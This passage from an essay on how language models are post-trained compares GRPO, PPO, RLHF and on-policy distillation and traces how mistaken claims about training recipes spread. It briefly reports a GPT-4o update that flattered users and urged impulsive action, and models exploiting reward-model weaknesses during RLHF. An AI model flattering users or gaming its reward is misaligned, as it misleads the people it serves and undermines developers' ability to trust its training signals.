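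The company had also applied reinforcement learning directly to a small model, training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, while the distilled model of the same size solved 72.6%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation works better for small models and needs far less computing power, but thought that progress beyond existing models might still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

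### GRPO and PPO on one problem

If the model writes four answers to the earlier problem about the baker's rolls, and only the first is the correct answer, 19, the outcome rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage $A_i$, a measure of how much better the answer was than the others in its group of $G$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

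The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct answer more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

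PPO compares the reward with its value network's prediction at every token. Let $V(s_t)$ be the prediction just before token $t$, and $r_t$ the reward at that token, which is zero until the answer ends. The usual formula is

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The developer chooses $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. PPO and GRPO then differ mainly in what they subtract from the same reward. PPO subtracts a separate prediction for each token, while GRPO subtracts one average for the group.

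A value network's predictions can help locate a mistake. Suppose a wrong answer computes 4 × 12 = 48 correctly and then writes 48 − 29 = 21. The network might predict a reward of 0.25 at the start and 0.9 after the correct multiplication. With $\lambda = 1$, the first token has an advantage of −0.25 and the wrong result "21" has −0.9, so the mistake is penalized more heavily. GRPO gives both tokens an advantage of −0.58.

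This works only if the predictions are good. DeepSeek argued that they are hard to learn for long chains of thought, since a model may later revise or contradict what it has written. A value network is also usually about as large as the language model, so training it takes a lot of memory and computing power. GRPO avoids both problems.

DeepSeek's own comparison is less favorable to GRPO than the popular account, in which PPO no longer works. In an appendix, DeepSeek describes training a 16-billion-parameter model on math problems with each algorithm. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, the default in most open-source code, but nearly matched it with $\lambda = 1$. DeepSeek called GRPO "a more practical alternative" because it needs less tuning and less memory.

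### Reasoning models trained with PPO

Two other Chinese developers soon showed that PPO could train reasoning models at a larger scale. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at StepFun and Tsinghua University repeated the R1-Zero experiment with ordinary PPO, setting $\lambda$ to 1, rewarding only correct answers and leaving out the KL penalty. ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) followed in April with a heavily modified PPO. Both projects started from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model, so their results can be compared with DeepSeek's GRPO run on that model.

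| Training run | Algorithm | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's run on Qwen 2.5 | GRPO | 47.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 48.1 |
| ByteDance's basic version | PPO, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 5 |
| DAPO | Modified GRPO | 50 |
| VAPO | Modified PPO | 60 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero also scored about half a point higher than DeepSeek's run on a mathematics test and a science test. These differences are small, and the two runs used different training questions, so the scores are best treated as a tie. Hu and colleagues emphasize that they needed only a tenth of the training steps, but each of their steps used 8,192 answers, compared with 512 for DeepSeek. Based on those settings, Open-Reasoner-Zero learned from nearly 10 million answers in about 1,200 steps, and DeepSeek's model learned from a little over 5 million. PPO matched GRPO here, but the comparison does not show that PPO learned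 more efficiently.

A team that had tried only ByteDance's basic version of PPO would have had good reason to switch to GRPO. Its value network started as a copy of a reward model, which had learned to score finished answers and misjudged unfinished ones. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the final reward hardly reached the early part of a long answer. A hundred tokens before the end, its weight is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.006, so the update there depends almost entirely on the value network's predictions. The model stopped reasoning and gave short, direct answers.

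VAPO trained the value network on the model's answers for 50 steps before changing the model itself. Without this step, the score reached only about 11. ByteDance also trained the value network with a $\lambda$ of 1 and the language model with a separate $\lambda$ that depended on the length of the answer.

VAPO's result establishes that a developer with a good value network could get state-of-the-art results with PPO after R1, but its 13-point lead over DeepSeek's run does not measure the advantage of PPO over GRPO. ByteDance took the GRPO score from DeepSeek's report instead of running GRPO itself. VAPO also borrowed methods from GRPO and its variant DAPO. Sampling 16 answers to each question, as GRPO does, contributed 5 points, and a DAPO technique that leaves more room for unlikely tokens to become probable contributed 14.

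GRPO's simplicity and lower memory use matter most to teams with little hardware. Reasoning training did not depend on it, since StepFun obtained much the same result without it. DeepSeek and StepFun both started with a capable base model and ran reinforcement learning at scale on many problems whose answers a program could check. Smaller base models had failed in DeepSeek's early experiments, growing repetitive as their answers became longer.

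### Biases in GRPO and its variants

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Sea AI Lab and universities in Singapore, found two flaws in GRPO itself, both caused by a division in the formula.

The standard version divides an answer's contribution by its length. In the example of the rolls, a wrong answer of 100 tokens receives a penalty of 0.0058 per token, and one of 1,000 tokens receives 0.00058 per token. This favors longer answers when the model is wrong and shorter answers when it is correct.

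Dividing by the standard deviation creates the other bias, because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles all the advantages. If only one is correct, it is 0.24, so the division multiplies them by about four.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". In the example, the advantages become 0.75 and −0.25. The team trained a small Qwen model with each version. The model trained with standard GRPO kept producing longer answers even when the reward was barely improving. The one trained with Dr. GRPO did not, and its wrong answers were much shorter. Longer answers during training are therefore not always a sign of better reasoning.

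It is less clear how far this applies to R1-Zero, because the formula in DeepSeek's report treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by length, although the code may have. Liu and colleagues also found the length bias outside GRPO, in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's, even though PPO's formula does not call for it. They showed that Dr. GRPO is equivalent to RLOO apart from a constant factor, and that it amounts to PPO's objective with a group average in place of the value network. The choice between GRPO and PPO is therefore less fundamental than one might think from their names.

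By late 2026, teaching material such as *What Broke & Why* covered these variants as a standard set of tools. This is better evidence of what people learn to use than of what large developers run. Lambert and Timbers' summary of 2026 recipes shows reinforcement learning in wide use, but the system card for GPT-6 Astra names no algorithm. Public evidence from 2026 therefore supports the continued importance of reinforcement learning far better than the dominance of any one algorithm.

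### The "aha moment"

A stronger version of the claim about pure reinforcement learning is that R1-Zero discovered by itself how to reflect on its work. In DeepSeek's main example, the model stops while solving an algebra problem, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and starts the problem again. DeepSeek also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" during training and found that their number grew to five to seven times what it was at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became much more common after step 8,000.

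Liu and colleagues tested whether the behavior was new by running DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, on 500 math problems. The base model already reflected on its work in a fair number of answers, writing in one, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The researchers identified such passages by combining a keyword list with another model's judgment, since either method alone produced false positives.

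Reflection did become more frequent in R1-Zero, so reinforcement learning strengthened a behavior the base model already had. DeepSeek's figures are compatible with this, because a fivefold increase in reflective words implies that some were there at the start. But in tests by Liu and colleagues, R1-Zero's correct answers were also eight times as long as the base model's, so a higher count of reflective words need not mean that reflection took up a larger share of each answer.

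The sudden rise of "wait" may also be partly due to a higher limit on answer length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum to 65,536 tokens, and the model's accuracy and average answer length both jumped. However, "wait" had already appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000. Sudden changes can happen with PPO too. In a smaller Open-Reasoner-Zero model, reward and answer length both began to rise faster around step 680, and Hu and colleagues noticed more pronounced reflection afterward.

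Reflection also doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers from R1-Zero to each question on which it had reflected at least once. For nearly half of these questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without. They note that reflection could still help the model explore during training.

The base model probably learned the habit from its pretraining data. DeepSeek acknowledges that this data contained a significant amount of worked reasoning, as well as web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before o1 and so could not have been trained on o1's output. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Large gains therefore did not require text from earlier reasoning models, but ordinary mathematical writing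 also contains second thoughts and corrections.

*Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) describes GRPO as reweighting what a base model can already do, and offers a proof that it cannot produce solutions outside the base model's range. In experiments with small models trained from scratch, GRPO helped on unfamiliar tasks only when the tasks suited tendencies the models had learned in pretraining. The limit is less strict than it sounds, because a large language model gives almost any text some small probability. Making a rare line of reasoning reliable can be a large practical improvement, as R1-Zero's AIME score shows.

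According to Scientific American, DeepSeek described the model in less humanlike terms in response to peer reviewers, but the published paper still has the "aha moment" and a remark on the "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, one of the reviewers, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, praised DeepSeek's openness but thought it premature to draw conclusions about what happens inside the models.

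People who used R1 also saw reasoning whose style DeepSeek had shaped, not the raw result of R1-Zero's training. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 often writes "I", because DeepSeek found that users preferred that style and put it into the cold-start data. DeepSeek warns in the appendix that such vivid reasoning may lead users to trust the model too much, and that it mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

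## The claim that RLHF is dead

DeepSeek-R1 convinced many people that post-training would come to rely on answers a program can check. By early 2026, some writers went further, claiming that developers had replaced training on human preferences, first with verifiable rewards and then with distillation. In *Post-Training in 2026*, Chavez describes the old recipe as pretraining followed by "RLHF with human preference labels" and declares, "That recipe is dead." Chavez cites DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex as models trained in other ways. *The End of RLHF?*, a February 2026 issue of the newsletter TheSequence, describes a similar shift away from "human bottlenecks".

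Chavez is more cautious in a list of frequently asked questions, conceding that RLHF "hasn't been fully replaced". The dates don't quite work either. Chavez calls the old recipe the standard of "twelve months ago", but the undated post cites work from March 2026, and Ai2 and DeepSeek had already published recipes with verifiable rewards by March 2025.

### The case for the claim

The claim has a solid basis, because human comparisons are no longer the main target of training in most published recipes. In his conversation with Timbers on Interconnects, Lambert went through InstructGPT's recipe and concluded that developers had moved on from almost every part of it. They use few human-written demonstrations, and reward models are no longer the key target of reinforcement learning. He thought developers probably still used some human preference data, but guessed that synthetic data played a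 much bigger role. He was speaking only about what is publicly known.

In a lecture on synthetic data, Lambert says synthetic answers have "largely won" for SFT, because models write better examples than most people at scale. He calls the picture for preference data "mixed".

A program that checks answers is faster and cheaper than a person and returns the same result every time. A reward model can also be exploited. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that larger and more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model during RLHF, particularly when the reward model was smaller or less capable.

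Automatic grading has also spread beyond mathematics and code. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) describes a training run on tool use in which the reward is the share of required criteria the model meets, minus a penalty for forbidden content. If the model tries to reach the environment's backend, the reward is −0.25 regardless of what else it has done. Nobody has to choose between two answers during such a run, but someone still has to set the criteria.

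### Three claims in one

"RLHF is dead" can mean that developers stopped using human labels, reward models or reinforcement learning. The table shows each of these separately for models whose developers disclosed enough.

| Model | Human preference labels | Learned reward model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AI comparisons for helpfulness | Yes | Yes |
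| Rufus-Air | No new ones | Yes | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 update | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down from users | Not stated | Yes |

Developers now use more reinforcement learning than they did in 2022. Chavez's subtitle lists GRPO among the methods that replaced RLHF, but NVIDIA used GRPO for the RLHF stage of Nemotron 3 Super.

Rufus-Air, an open model from September 2026, shows why human labels and reward models should be tracked separately. *Rufus-Air* (2026) defines RLHF as reinforcement learning "against a learned reward model". Its developers collected no new human judgments and scored answers with an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. This stage produced the final model. The developers left out prompts with complex instructions because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer met all the constraints. That is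 a good reason to use other rewards for such tasks, but the developers still found RLHF useful for conversation.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4o

OpenAI gave one of its fullest accounts of its reward signals after a failure. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

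According to OpenAI, post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from several sources. These rewards reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users, and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

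OpenAI did not publish how it combines these signals, but a weighted average with invented numbers shows how adding one can change what a model learns. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 20% of the reward, the candid answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60.

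OpenAI thought something like this had happened. Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse. Its tests didn't catch this. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers had found its behavior "slightly off".

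This is good evidence that reactions from real people entered the reward for a major OpenAI model in 2025, but weaker evidence for the form of RLHF that InstructGPT made famous. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, whereas OpenAI's contractors had ranked several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI also didn't say what the primary signal was, so we don't know whether it was a reward model trained on human comparisons.

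OpenAI's two posts on the incident describe thumbs ratings slightly differently. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, presents them as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models to apply its principles. The second calls them an additional reward signal introduced in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, for example to select training examples, but neither post explains the discrepancy.

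### The RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super

One of Chavez's three examples contradicts the claim. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA describes SFT followed by three stages of reinforcement learning: RLVR, software engineering and finally RLHF, which was meant to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users.

For RLHF, NVIDIA trained a generative reward model, a language model that writes out a judgment of the answers. NVIDIA could also give this model written principles to steer its judgments on topics such as safety. The training data still consisted of human labels, drawn from two existing collections of human preferences and "some more recently collected human preference data".

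NVIDIA also used this reward model throughout the first stage, which it calls reinforcement learning "from Verifiable Rewards". That stage covered chat and safety as well as mathematics and code. Human preferences therefore influenced training in this stage even though verifiable rewards don't require them, and anyone who classifies recipes by stage name will miss that.

NVIDIA's *Stage 2*, a guide to running a version of the recipe on open data, lists RLHF as the last of six steps. RLHF uses 72 machines with eight GPUs each, compared with 109 for RLVR. It is the only step with a KL penalty. The guide doesn't explain why, but the choice fits the penalty's original purpose of guarding against an unreliable reward model. The guide also doesn't give the length of each step, so the machine counts don't show what share of the computing power went to RLHF.

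The size of the benefit is also unknown. No published figure supports Timbers's remark about large gains from this stage, because *Nemotron 3 Super* gives scores only for the finished model. That model scored 73.9 on Arena-Hard-V2, a test of open-ended answers, against 75.2 for a Qwen model of similar size and 90.3 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Without a score from just before RLHF, no one can work out how many of the 73.9 points RLHF contributed.

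RLHF can also damage a model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes running it on answers both with and without a chain of thought. Some test scores rose slightly, but the model became so much worse at following instructions that it could not fully recover its gains from RLVR. The developers then ran RLHF only on answers with a chain of thought.

NVIDIA kept using RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) has a section on it, as does the reinforcement learning part of *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (October 2026), which describes reusing the reward model built for Nemotron 3 Ultra. These reports all cover one company's models, so they disprove Chavez's claim about "every major model" but not a weaker claim about most major models.

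### What OpenAI's and Google's cards disclose

Chavez gives no details about how OpenAI trained GPT-5.3 Codex, and OpenAI's system cards for later models would not settle whether it used RLHF. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among the training data. This confirms people contributed, but they could have written answers, compared them or designed problems. OpenAI introduces the list with "Like OpenAI's other models", so it may be standard wording.

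In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits the model's better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning". The grader could still be a reward model, a language model applying written criteria or a program.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists "human-preference data" in the post-training dataset, alongside instruction tuning data and reinforcement learning data. The claim that human labels are gone is therefore false for that model, although the list does not show whether Google used them for a reward model, for DPO or for something else. The Gemini 3 Pro card is only indirect evidence about the newer Gemini 4 Argon, for which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a separate card updated in October 2026. Anthropic's cards show that it also still has people compare answers.

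Lambert writes in his book's chapter on reasoning that reasoning models trained with RLVR "still utilize large amounts of RLHF". Google's card and NVIDIA's reports are compatible with this, but only NVIDIA's show how human preferences enter the reward.

### How multi-teacher on-policy distillation works

The second half of the claim is that distillation has taken over. Several 2026 recipes do end with a new stage, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which merges specialist models into one. According to Lambert and Timbers, MOPD first appeared in the recipe for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash model.

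MOPD addresses a problem that comes with large-scale reinforcement learning. If a developer trains one model on many kinds of tasks at once, each kind contributes only a few examples to every update, and progress on one can cost performance on another. Specialists avoid this, and separate teams can train them in parallel. NVIDIA describes the procedure for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* in detail:

1. **Train the student.** NVIDIA fine-tunes the base model and then trains it with RLVR on all kinds of tasks.
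2. **Train the teachers.** It trains more than ten specialists, for example in software engineering, search, competitive programming and chat. Each has its own mix of SFT and reinforcement learning.
3. **Let the student answer.** The student writes one answer to each prompt, and NVIDIA sends the answer to the teacher for that subject.
4. **Score every token.** The teacher writes nothing. It only calculates how probable it would have found each token in the student's answer.
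5. **Update the student.** Training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student does and lowers the probability of the others.

NVIDIA then trained additional teachers starting from the improved student and ran a second round.

In symbols, the student $\pi_\theta$ receives this signal for token $y_t$ from the teacher $\pi^{T}$, where $s_t$ is the prompt and the answer so far:

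$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi^{T}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

The sum of these signals, averaged over the student's own answers, is the negative of the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^{T})$, so maximizing it moves the student toward the teacher. This direction is called reverse KL. Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's answers minimizes the divergence in the other direction, because it averages over text the teacher wrote.

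In the problem about the baker's rolls, suppose the student correctly computes 4 × 12 = 48 but then incorrectly writes 48 − 29 = 21. The student gave "48" a probability of 90% and the teacher gives it 95%, so the signal is about +0.05. The student gave "21" a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 2%, so the signal is about −3.4. Nearly all of the correction applies to the mistake, whereas GRPO would penalize both tokens equally.

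In MOPD, the teacher replaces the reference model in InstructGPT's KL penalty and no separate reward remains, so whatever the student learns about good answers comes from the teachers. NVIDIA trained Ultra's chat teacher through several rounds of RLHF and mixed RLHF into the training of the teacher for instruction following and factuality. Distillation then passed the results on to the final model. This recipe still uses RLHF, but at an earlier step, where it is easier to overlook.

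It is less clear how much of this comes from human judgments. NVIDIA used a larger reward model and more training data than before, but its description of the chat teacher doesn't include the share of comparisons made by people.

The scores below compare Ultra before MOPD, after both rounds, and the teacher for each subject.

| Test | Before | After | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
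| Command-line tasks (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| Customer service (TauBench Telecom) | 82.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90% |
| Office work (GDPval) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| Avoiding made-up answers (OmniScience) | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
| Difficult expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

On command-line tasks, the student outperformed its teacher, perhaps because it also learned from teachers in related subjects. But some of the gains came from a warmup before MOPD, in which NVIDIA briefly fine-tuned the student on data like the teachers' own. Without this warmup, the office score reached only 35.3. According to NVIDIA, a teacher's probabilities are unreliable for text it would rarely write, so the student and teacher need to resemble each other first.

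The small gain on expert questions shows another limit of MOPD. The teacher for general reasoning had learned from DeepSeek-V4-Pro solutions that the student had never seen. MOPD can only adjust what the student writes, so it teaches little about lines of reasoning the student rarely tries.

### Which 2026 recipes use it

The table lists recipes published in 2026. The entries marked "outsiders' summary" come from Lambert and Timbers.

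| Model | Date | Main stages | MOPD | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | January | SFT, about six teachers, MOPD | Yes | Outsiders' summary |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January | SFT, joint reinforcement learning on text and images | Not reported | Outsiders' summary |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February | SFT, three stages of reinforcement learning | Not reported | Outsiders' summary |
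| DeepSeek V4 | April | More than ten specialists, MOPD | Yes | Outsiders' summary |
| Nemotron 3 Super | April | SFT, RLVR, software engineering, RLHF | Not reported | Stated by NVIDIA |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June | SFT, RLVR, more than ten teachers, MOPD | Yes | Stated by NVIDIA |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | June | Three specialists, SFT on their answers, reinforcement learning | Not reported | Outsiders' summary |
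| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October | Reinforcement learning, specialist teachers, MOPD | Yes | Stated by NVIDIA |

Microsoft also trained specialists but merged them by fine-tuning on their answers, as DeepSeek had done for V3.2. Timbers called this a "conservative recipe" and meant it as praise, because changing too many things at once can ruin a training run. He also said he was not sure how much better MOPD is than this simpler method.

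The summary is a little misleading about two models. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Lambert and Timbers list SFT followed directly by MOPD, omitting the RLVR stage in between. This makes it look as if distillation had replaced general reinforcement learning. Lambert also had trouble working out from NVIDIA's results table which model MOPD had started from. For GLM-5, their list of stages contains no distillation, but the caption of their diagram mentions "cross-stage distillation", so the recipe does include distillation, though not MOPD.

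NVIDIA's later models give mixed evidence. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used MOPD on Super but not on Lightning. It found that some of Super's test scores peaked after a few steps of distillation and then declined. In the mix it describes, NVIDIA gave an alignment teacher 30%, more than any one of the three teachers for images and video.

### Two meanings of distillation

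In all these recipes, distillation means merging a developer's own specialists. In news and policy debates, the same word often means training on the outputs of a rival's model, usually without permission. On Interconnects, Timbers distinguished the two and said he suspected Chinese labs of doing both, though he cited no evidence. Lambert agreed that the term is "horribly overloaded". In a third use, older than both, a large model teaches a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) says this use is still everywhere.

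To run MOPD, a developer needs the teacher's probability for every token the student writes, which it can easily get from its own models. A closed rival usually sells only text, so a developer copying it normally collects its answers and uses them for SFT. Whether a report mentions on-policy distillation is therefore no evidence of whether the company copied ChatGPT or Claude.

A single recipe can contain both kinds of distillation. NVIDIA distilled its own teachers into Nemotron 3 Ultra, but it had trained some of them on other companies' outputs. The general reasoning teacher learned from 545,431 math solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, among other data. For the student's SFT, NVIDIA used answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, Z.ai's GLM-5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. NVIDIA disclosed all this, and anyone can download these models, so it was not secretly copying a closed model. But "Ultra was distilled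 from DeepSeek" and "Ultra was distilled from NVIDIA's own specialists" are both partly true, and a short retelling could easily keep only one of them.

### Whether everyone now uses on-policy distillation

The next folk narrative may be that everyone now uses on-policy distillation. Like earlier ones, it has a new acronym, several impressive models and a simple story about what came before. Hugging Face writes that distillation is "widely used" in the recipes of 2026's frontier models, which is fair for all kinds of distillation together but would be false for MOPD alone. Lambert and Timbers write that MOPD "isn't universal yet but it's surging".

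Interest in the method is growing. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a November paper that proposes a unified MOPD recipe, cites several other new variants. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the method on small models, merging five 4-billion-parameter teachers into a 0.8-billion-parameter student that reads text in images. But researchers often publish variants because a method is not yet settled. The OvisOCR3 team got better results when the student matched the teacher's probabilities for several possible tokens at each step. NVIDIA had tried much the same approach for Ultra, and it did worse on some agent tasks than scoring only the token the student had written.

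*A Full View of Industrial Post-Training Practice* (walkinglabs, 2026), a course page based on public documents up to May, describes post-training as "an entire production system" in which SFT, preference optimization and verifiable rewards operate together. It does not name a single successor to RLHF. This description is less memorable than "RLHF is dead", but it fits NVIDIA's reports much better.

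The evidence for "everyone" also leaves out the companies with the strongest models. The survey by Lambert and Timbers covers developers that publish their recipes, and most of the models in it have downloadable weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have merged specialists this way for years, or may never have done it. Their cards for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro do not give enough detail to tell.

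## What the cases have in common and where they differ

All six stories began with an accurate statement that people then wrongly applied to another model, another company or a whole training recipe. For example, OpenAI did train InstructGPT with PPO, DPO can replace a reward model and PPO, and DeepSeek did train R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone.

The second column lists the earliest datable sources, so people may have made the same claims earlier in conversation or on social media.

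| Claim | First traceable source | Best document for or against | What was right | How long it lasted | How it was corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF | OpenAI's InstructGPT announcement, January 2022 | Against: OpenAI's model index | Human ratings selected the training data | About ten months, with traces in 2023 | Private sources told janus, then OpenAI published the index |
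| DPO replaced RLHF | Andrew Ng's newsletter letter, January 2024 | For and against: Meta's Llama 3 paper | Many open projects adopted DPO, and Meta dropped PPO | Since January 2024 | Partly, by experiments in 2024 and by newer recipes |
| Claude learns from AI feedback instead of human feedback | Abstract of Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, 2022 | Against: the Claude 3 model card | AI feedback replaced human labels for harmlessness and in character training | Since 2022, with repetitions in 2026 | Only indirectly, by Anthropic's lists of methods |
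| o1 relied on tree search and process rewards | Speculation about Q*, November 2023 | None settles it | OpenAI had studied process rewards | Until at least June 2026 for process rewards | Partly, by Lambert in December 2024 |
| DeepSeek made R1 by pure reinforcement learning, and GRPO was essential | DeepSeek's own phrase, 2025 | Against: the list of stages in DeepSeek's report | The first half describes R1-Zero | Until at least September 2025 | The report contained the right account from the start |
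| RLHF is dead | TheSequence, February 2026 | Against: NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super report | Human comparisons are no longer the main target in most published recipes | Since early 2026 | Not yet, though NVIDIA's reports contradict it |

Each claim is partly true, which probably helped it last. Someone who quickly checks a claim will find a real document that seems to support it.

### How the mistakes arose

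The mistake about text-davinci-002 arose partly because people credited a research paper's method to a product of the same name, and janus may also have taken insiders' silence for agreement. OpenAI's texts document the confusion over the name. The effect of the silence is less certain, because the evidence for it is janus's memory of how a belief had formed months earlier.

Two other mechanisms are documented in that anyone can compare the original with the retelling. Some retellings dropped hedges, as de Gregorio's did with Ng's letter on DPO. Others reduced a recipe with many stages to a single method, as press coverage of R1 did. The comparison proves that something was lost, but not how many readers formed their beliefs from the shorter version.

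The remaining mechanisms are inferences about why people found a claim convincing:

- **Open models stood in for closed ones.** The DAIR.AI Academy page on DPO is an example. Authors can describe only the recipes they can read, so this mistake is easy to make.
- **A word had two meanings.** Specialists demonstrably use "RLHF" in a narrow and a broad sense, and "search" and "distillation" have the same problem. It is an inference that this ambiguity led people to believe that DPO had ended RLHF.
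- **Developers dropped hints.** OpenAI's 2023 paper on checking reasoning steps and its plots of o1's performance encouraged the belief in process rewards and search. Nothing shows that OpenAI intended this.
- **People read a sequence of papers as a sequence of replacements.** This probably contributed to "RLHF is dead". Researchers write papers about new methods, and a developer that keeps using an old one has little reason to announce it.

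Even a good summary can encourage the last mistake. The recipe review on Interconnects gives each period one characteristic recipe, from InstructGPT in 2022 to merged specialists in 2026. But according to the same review, Xiaomi trained the specialist teachers for MiMo-V2-Flash with "older style" recipes, so the older methods were still in use as part of the new one.

### Information cascades

Economists have a model of how a false belief can spread even among people who reason well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation where a person does best to ignore their own information and copy the people who decided before them. People in the model decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones decided but not why.

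Suppose several writers decide in turn whether to repeat a claim that a lab used tree search. The claim has a 50% chance of being true at the start. Each writer has one private clue, which is right 75% of the time, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

1. The first writer's clue supports the claim, so the writer repeats it. Everyone else can work out what the clue was, and the odds that the claim is true rise to 3 to 1.
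2. The second writer also repeats it. This is weaker evidence, because a writer with a contrary clue would have faced even odds and might have repeated the claim after a coin toss. The second repetition has a probability of 87.5% if the claim is true and 62.5% if it is false. It therefore multiplies the odds by 1.4, to 4.2 to 1.
3. The third writer has a clue against the claim, which divides the odds by 3. They are still 1.4 to 1, a probability of 58%, so this writer repeats the claim too.

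The fourth writer and everyone after them know that the third would have repeated the claim whatever the clue was, so they learn nothing from the third repetition or any later one. A thousand repetitions contain no more evidence than the first two. With clues of this quality, the group settles on the right answer 81% of the time and the wrong one 19% of the time. If the writers had published their clues, a large group would almost always have reached the right answer.

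The third writer was in much the same position as the reader in the o1 story who doubted that o1 used search until Lambert's early posts suggested otherwise. Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that a well-informed person who goes first can have too much influence. If the first person's information is slightly better than everyone else's, the second person follows, and later people lose the benefit of the second person's own judgment. Lambert knew more than most observers of o1 and published early.

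The model fits badly in other ways. Writers on post-training often give their reasons, as Zeng and colleagues did at length for process rewards, so readers can judge the reasoning as well as the conclusion. The writers' clues are also not independent. Many people who were wrong about text-davinci-002 may have read the same OpenAI announcement and made the same mistake without copying one another.

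In the model, cascades also break easily. A public clue weaker than any one person's private information can break a cascade because the cascade contains so little evidence. In the example, an average of one public clue per thousand people raises the chance of settling on the right answer from 81% to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. Yet a paper credited FeedME to the InstructGPT paper almost a year after OpenAI published its model index. This is probably because many real readers never see a public correction, whereas everyone in the model does.

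A widely repeated claim can still be well founded. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that learning from others can combine scattered information efficiently, but that a cascade can also stop learning completely. How well founded a claim is depends on how many of the people repeating it had evidence of their own.

### How citation can create a fact

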